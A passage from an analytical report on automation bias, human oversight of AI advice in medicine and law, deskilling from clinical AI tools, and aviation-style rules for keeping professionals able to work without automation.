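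The AMA's policy is that whoever requires doctors to use an AI system should be liable if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk of harm. The principle could easily extend to nurses. If a hospital required nurses to start the sepsis protocol unless a doctor agreed to an override, a nurse who objected but could not reach a doctor in time would have a defence, and the hospital would be liable. The defence would not cover a nurse who never looked at the patient.

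## Do professionals disagree with AI when they should, and does it help?

A law that protects professionals who override AI recommendations helps patients only if the recommendations they override are bad. Researchers can test whether they are by giving clinicians a mixture of good and bad advice and recording which they accept.

In the 2023 experiment that Mia Bonta cited in support of AB 1979, researchers showed written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half the clinicians also saw images that explained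 what the model had relied on.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% correct | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians who saw explanations of a biased model did only about 2 percentage points better with it than those who didn't, and that difference could have been due to chance. The explanations showed that the model relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have alerted clinicians to the bias.

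Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. On these figures, a tool that was biased for more than about one patient in five would lower clinicians' average accuracy.

### Does experience help?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes another experiment from before language models were common in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

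| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but little when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. These figures probably exaggerate the problem in real clinics, because the researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than a clinical tool's would be, and no patient depended on the answers.

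*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often than others did. A hospital that puts a junior doctor on the night shift with a sepsis alert may therefore be relying on the alert more than it acknowledges in its policy.

An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. In the earlier sepsis example, the alert missed 13 patients per 1,000 stays. If clinicians respond to a missing alert as these readers did, they will catch fewer of those 13 than they would without the alert system.

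Some of this would happen with human advice too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can generate a fluent justification for its answer, so a wrong diagnosis may sound as well reasoned as a right one. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group got error-free advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

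In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors scored 84.9% when given error-free advice and 73.3% when the advice contained errors in half the cases. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. Nobody told the doctors to use ChatGPT, but about 70% did, NEJM Clinician reports. They deferred to it with no pressure from an employer, a target or the threat of discipline.

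In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested advice that came with sources. They developed CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before a language model writes an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with CORA.

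The citations may also have led some doctors to abandon correct answers. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary how good the citations looked, so doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously.

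Studies like these can also overstate automation bias, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

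When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it put the same diagnosis first 55.8% of the time. But doctors who never saw it also gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because they misread the case in the same way. The wrong suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance. Blaming the AI for every shared mistake would overstate its influence roughly threefold. The study is also limited because the unaided doctors could not look anything up and the company that makes the assistant took part in the research.

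Pathologists in another experiment estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were cancerous, first alone and then with AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologists moved their estimates across an important threshold, 25%, to agree with the AI. These changes were right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all assessments, but in many of the 560 the pathologists could not have made this mistake, because the AI was right or they were already wrong. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

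There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying. But the comparison doesn't show whether a doctor would have caught a dangerous mistake.

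### Court staff and law students

Law has fewer experiments, and the most useful one concerns a routine task. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor without a trial, but it must first check that the creditor has met the legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of about four minutes on each case, which has about 55 pages of documents. In that time they must verify more than a dozen requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each.

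In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments and found that the court should have refused 4% and reduced the amount in another 10%. They built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and highlights the relevant passage in the original document. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement.

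The students had more time than court staff do, so the assistant might help more in a real court. But with only four minutes, staff might check fewer of the highlighted passages. An average gain in accuracy can hide this problem, as it did with the dermatology doctors, who improved overall while giving up some correct answers.

Earlier trials of AI in legal work mostly found that it saved time. Worledge and colleagues describe one in which 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality. In another, with 206 students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time they needed by 30%, while AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Highlighting directs lawyers back to the document, which they might skip if they had a summary.

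### Rejecting good advice

Professionals also make the opposite mistake. The figures that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to count both kinds of error in the same experiment:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Number of decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

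In 17 cases, the doctors gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one or another wrong one. In 61 cases, they started with a wrong answer and also ended with one, even though CORA was right. They therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

This was partly because CORA was usually right, so the doctors had more chances to reject good advice than bad. They resisted bad advice 65% of the time and accepted good advice 64% of the time. Encouraging people to be more sceptical of a tool that is usually right can therefore make the results worse, even if it prevents some harm from automation bias.

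In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists similarly gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of a chest X-ray. They also treated the prediction as separate evidence, although the AI had looked at the same image. The second mistake makes a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

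Judges who set bail in some American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence, and they may override its recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A minority did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Adam Hart did something similar when he rejected the sepsis protocol because of a catheter he could see.

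Bail decisions are harder to evaluate than diagnoses because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may also care about things the risk score leaves out, such as whether the defendant would lose a job or the care of a child. Some departures from the score that look like prediction errors may therefore be reasonable decisions about what matters.

### Does the human's final say improve results?

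Researchers can compare a person using AI with the same person working without it, or with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. The second comparison matters more for non-delegation rules, because they require a human even when the AI would do better without one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have combined the results of many experiments in two meta-analyses to answer both questions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Both papers report differences in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared.

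| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human with AI, compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 result means roughly that a typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, the person and the AI together still did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

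The second comparison is demanding because an organization often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better, and choosing the winner after the experiment favours whichever scored well by chance. It also rests on 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis, from 2026, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for that analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples themselves. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results point the same way.

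The average in the 2024 analysis also includes opposite results. Humans and AI together beat either alone when the human was stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In one of the experiments, people who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

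If that is right, the value of the human's final say will fall as AI improves, at least on tasks where both have the same information. The dermatology experiment already shows this. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for doctors who had seen its advice. Someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or CORA would have reached 94%, so the doctors knew things that could have improved on CORA's answers, but they couldn't reliably tell when they knew better. CORA also ran on a fairly weak model in this test. On a larger set of similar questions, GPT-5 scored about 93% without a doctor or search system.

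### Trials with doctors and patients

Results were similar in randomized trials with doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

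Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes one in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Written cases have their own bias, however. They give the doctor and the AI the same facts, which somebody has already chosen as the ones that matter. A nurse at the bedside may notice that a patient looks much worse than the chart suggests. Experiments with written cases remove this advantage, so they can show how well people weigh advice but will understate what people can add in a hospital.

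The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to one in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

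| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI also let the clinic find more cancers without increasing false alarms.

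In the trial, which had about 53,000 women in each group, clinics found roughly 74 more cancers with AI, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found at the next screening or never caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment. It also had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it shows that radiologists did better with AI but not how much they added to what the AI could do alone.

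AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its screening results are easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it for a few seconds, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that produced it, and a busy doctor may not. The idea is plausible and would also explain why the highlighted court documents helped, but nobody has tested it directly.

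### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Ben Green (2021), who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, people cannot notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as the policies require. Second, because the policies still look like a safeguard, they make flawed tools seem legitimate and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm.

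Suppose a welfare office buys a fraud score that is too inaccurate to use. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker reviews every decision. The caseworker usually agrees with the score, and the office keeps using it. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the caseworker takes the blame. Without the rule requiring this review, the office might have had to defend the score itself.

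Green would put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

The second flaw has become more relevant since Green wrote. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House to state legislatures. Some experimental evidence also supports Green's worry about legitimacy. Sele and Chugunova found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if a human could adjust its output, even though the adjustments made the results less accurate.

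The first flaw is real, but Green states it too strongly. The dermatology doctors resisted wrong advice about two times in three, and the people who classified birds improved on an AI that was weaker than they were. A minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm. These people could oversee an AI system to some extent, and how well they did so depended on the task, their skill and what they could see. Working conditions matter too. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). Employers can change schedules, so time pressure is a weaker reason to give up on oversight than a limit of human ability would be.

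Oversight rules can also help keep decisions accountable, as the California Federation of Labor Unions argued, because a licensing board can discipline a person but not software. Green could fairly reply that such accountability is worth little if the person had no real influence on the decision.

Hospitals need both institutional review and professional judgment. A hospital committee can correct a badly set alert threshold, but it can't see that a particular patient has a catheter. Green's demand for evidence is a good addition to laws that protect professional judgment. AB 1979, for example, doesn't require a hospital to test whether clinicians can catch an AI tool's mistakes.

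Public approval is harder to apply to a private hospital or law firm than to a government agency. A regulator could ask for the evidence instead, but would need staff who can assess it.

### What has been tried

One common proposal is to have professionals **judge the case first** and see the AI's advice afterwards, which should at least ensure that they form their own view. Everett and colleagues found that doctors improved whether AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the trial gives no strong reason to insist on either order. The dermatology doctors and the pathologists all recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, but they still abandoned some correct answers. Judging first also creates a record, so an employer can see whether a doctor already agreed with the software or changed their answer to match it.

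**Explanations** have had mixed results. They had no significant effect on combined performance in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 version, people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The type of explanation probably matters. Worledge and colleagues distinguish accounts of how a model reasoned, which can make people rely on it too much, from evidence that lets them check its answer. A highlighted date in a court file is easy to check against the claim, but a textbook passage can be accurate and still not apply to the patient, which may be why CORA's citations sometimes misled doctors.

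Software can also **show how uncertain it is**. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from displaying the AI's confidence. A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong, and only if the user acts on it.

Nobody yet knows how much **training** helps. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still scored 14 points lower when given flawed advice, so a hospital should not assume that a course solves the problem. But the trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

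Feedback on past decisions could help, because people can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. None of the trials described here measured how much this would reduce errors. Dratsch's experiment, in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first bad one, suggests that a short run of good advice can lead people to trust a system too much. Feedback would have to cover enough cases to include some of the system's failures. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a doctor would need to see about 50 cases to expect one error.

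The most promising change is to give the person and the AI different parts of the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, too few for a clear answer. In the 2026 version, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, against the human alone and against whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the division caused the improvement. The Swedish screening trial partly divided the work, with the AI sorting the scans and the radiologists concentrating on the ones most likely to show cancer. A sepsis alert can do this too, if the software monitors every patient's record and the nurse's job is to examine the patient instead of approving the score.

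## Can professionals stay able to judge without the AI?

Dividing the work between a nurse and a sepsis alert only helps if the nurse can still recognize sepsis without the alert. An experienced nurse may lose that skill by relying on the software, a problem called deskilling. A new nurse may never acquire it, because the software was there from the first shift. These problems need different remedies, because practice may restore a faded skill but not one the nurse never learned.

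### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

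*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. A trial at the centers switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it.

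Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. If the researchers are right, the doctors lost a habit of searching more than they lost knowledge. Such doctors are unlikely to have forgotten within months what an adenoma looks like.

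The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

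Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers couldn't adjust for everything, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell the most, by about 12 points, at the center where it was initially highest, at 39.7%. It fell much less at the two centers that started at around 22%.

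One result in the study fits the rival explanations at least as well as it fits deskilling. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. Hurried doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

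It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

### Did later studies find the same thing?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows how often the Norwegian doctors found at least one polyp (the general term for such growths) of 5 millimeters or more.

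| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' average of 36.3% in the last phase is misleadingly high because the three with the lowest initial rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in that phase. A comparison that accounts for differences between doctors shows almost no change.

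This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Leaving out polyps under 5 millimeters could also hide a decline in finding them.

The measurements were also timed differently. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even then, doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI would remain in the same position as the Polish ones, and might be at their worst on the day the system failed.

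A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the study was done at a single center, and the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

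So the Polish result remains an unconfirmed warning. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other parts of the job. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

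### Lost skills outside medicine

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying too much on AI would erode their skills. These worries are weak evidence of actual skill loss, because people are not always good judges of their own abilities.

A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems in Helsinki, provides more direct evidence. It followed a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, but forgetting is more plausible after ten years of relying on software than after the Polish doctors' three months. Rinta-Kahila predicts similar problems in law.

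### Trainees who never learn

The clearest experiment on learning with AI comes from software engineering. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 engineers, most of them junior (InfoQ, 2026), two tasks using a programming library unfamiliar to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

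The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI that writes code. Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells AI coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in this result. However, the engineers took the quiz straight after the tasks, and those who kept using the library might have caught up.

How people use AI seems to matter, as well as whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants could ask an AI for help only in the middle of three phases. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. The researchers link the harm to help that replaced people's own reasoning, and say that using AI is not necessarily harmful.

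In medicine, AI helps trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion by combining randomized trials. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports records from one hospital, where five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% without, although they did only 33 with it. These results measure how trainees perform with the tool, and they may perform better with it without learning anything from it.

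None of the Polish, Norwegian or Japanese studies of deskilling followed beginners who had AI from their first day, and those are the people most likely never to acquire the skill. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and were 41 years old on average.

AI can also teach. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues) cites a study in which an AI training system made graduate students better at diagnosis. A teaching tool can ask a student to find the growth before revealing it, whereas a clinical tool marks it immediately because the patient is waiting. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly notes that the effect on people's later unaided ability varies substantially with the design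 of the tool. It argues that the data now collected on AI use measure what people produce with AI much better than what they learn, but it does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### How aviation keeps pilots in practice

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and their regulators have tried several ways to preserve the skill of flying by hand.

The oldest kind of rule requires recent experience. The US regulation *Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR, requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of airplane they will fly. Those made in an approved simulator count. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, a pilot who misses the deadline must requalify under an examiner's supervision. The test includes an engine failure during takeoff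 and an instrument landing in the lowest visibility allowed.

The rule also binds the airline, which may not use a pilot who lacks the required experience. This gives the airline a reason to schedule the practice and pay for it. A doctor's duty to stay competent, by contrast, falls mostly on the doctor.

But the rule guarantees very little flying by hand. A pilot can satisfy it with a few minutes at the controls and use the autopilot for most of the 90 days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, found an increase in manual handling errors. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert to airlines, it warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an airplane gets into trouble.

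The FAA later required airlines to train pilots to fly more maneuvers by hand, including recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable speed reading. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it also advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, occasionally for the whole departure and arrival. It said the captain should decide when this is safe. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless airlines had scientific evidence for the number.

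The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says that every pilot should be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft", and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise. Airlines do not have to follow this advice. For private pilots, the FAA relies more on testing. AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked* reports that the agency has told instructors to emphasise manual flying more in pilots' periodic reviews.

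There is little evidence on how well these measures work. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that, nine years after its first alert, the FAA was concerned about persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. The measures may have helped, since pilots might have been worse without them, but nobody can point to a clear improvement.

Research on how pilots regain their skill is more encouraging. *Safety Advisory 10B*, from the Pan-American aviation safety group RASG-PA, cites a 2011 analysis in which pilots recovered up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. This suggests that short, regular sessions could preserve much of a pilot's skill. But a pilot whose automation fails close to the ground doesn't have five minutes to practise, and the finding applies only to people who once had the skill.

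### What could licensing boards require?

A licensing board could require doctors to do some of their work without AI. Suppose an endoscopist does 600 colonoscopies a year and turns the AI off for one in ten. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 points, as the randomized trials found, the doctor will miss adenomas in about five patients a year that would have been found with AI. If AI makes no difference in ordinary practice, as a meta-analysis of non-randomized studies found, turning it off will lead to almost no additional missed adenomas. Nobody knows whether one in ten is the right share, so the FAA's warning about quotas applies here.

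Pilots avoid most of this downside by practising in simulators. Doctors who read scans could practise on old images, and endoscopists could watch recorded colonoscopies without the AI's markings, though this wouldn't exercise their skill with the instrument. For lawyers the downside is mainly the extra time, since a trainee can draft a contract unaided and a supervisor can correct it before the client sees it.

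The second option is testing. To judge an individual doctor, a board would do better to use a standard set of recorded cases with known answers than to check the doctor's detection rate without AI, because each doctor does too few unaided colonoscopies. Showing reliably that one doctor's rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and another 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over both periods combined. A hospital could, however, pool the results of all its doctors to check them as a group.

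Research on competitive programmers gives some support for tests without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that enforces no limit on AI. Among ordinary users, those whose practice style was associated with AI tended to improve more slowly. Users who had reached elite contests that prohibit AI did not show this pattern, perhaps because those contests had filtered out people who let AI do their practice for them. The data are observational, but they illustrate why a board can't judge a candidate by AI-assisted work alone, since two candidates with very different skills can produce the same work with AI.

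The third option is to make trainees complete a number of cases without AI before they qualify. It is the only option aimed directly at people who never learn to judge cases themselves, but it takes supervisors' time and perhaps leads to some missed diagnoses. In another letter about the Polish study, two Israeli gastroenterologists recommended periodic sessions without AI for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. But Mori and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether trainees should start using AI immediately or only after they have learned the basics.

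Some of these ideas have reached professional guidance. The European curriculum says that doctors who use AI should be competent in standard endoscopy, and that clinics should monitor detection rates before, during and after introducing AI. A clinic that sees unwanted effects may consider removing the AI. The curriculum comes from a professional society rather than a licensing board, and it states that its recommendations "are not rules" and do not set a legal standard of care. Mori told Lenharo in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

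A medical board that wanted to copy aviation would also have to regulate employers, which medical boards usually can't do. Legislators could instead use hospital licensing law to bar hospitals from assigning a doctor to work without AI unless the doctor had recently done so.

### Are all these skills worth keeping?

Professions regularly abandon skills, and patients often benefit. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive in Ohio. Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons, trained to operate through small incisions or with robots, would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. Time might have been better spent on learning the new skill than on preserving the old one.

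The usual reply, that someone must be able to tell when the AI fails, is convincing when the failure is silent. If an AI system for colonoscopy crashes, the clinic can postpone the appointments. But if a software update makes the system miss flat growths, nothing on the screen will look wrong, and a doctor who has stopped searching will miss them too. Chehade's surgeons had an advantage because they could usually see when an operation was going badly.

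But it doesn't follow that everyone must keep every skill. A hospital could have a few experts review a sample of recordings without AI and compare their findings with the system's. That would catch a fault affecting many patients and cost much less than having every doctor practice without AI. It would not, however, help the patient whose case is unusual today, such as the woman in Nevada with the dialysis catheter. The case for compulsory practice is therefore strongest in work like emergency nursing, where a mistake can kill within hours and only the person at the bedside can notice it.

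## Which parts of the older rules carry over to AI advice?

Legal writers proposed applying the corporate practice of medicine doctrine to computers long before hospitals had AI alerts. In 2001 Monnich wanted states to revive the doctrine for medicine practised over the internet. One website offered typed consultations with a doctor for $50. He described a study in which two German researchers, posing as a transplant patient with painful blisters, asked 17 medical websites for advice. Ten replied and five of those gave the right diagnosis, while a self-described nutritionist recommended rain water and dandelions.

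The doctrine fit that last case poorly because it stops companies from controlling doctors, and the nutritionist was not a doctor under anyone's control. Ordinary licensing law would have fit better.

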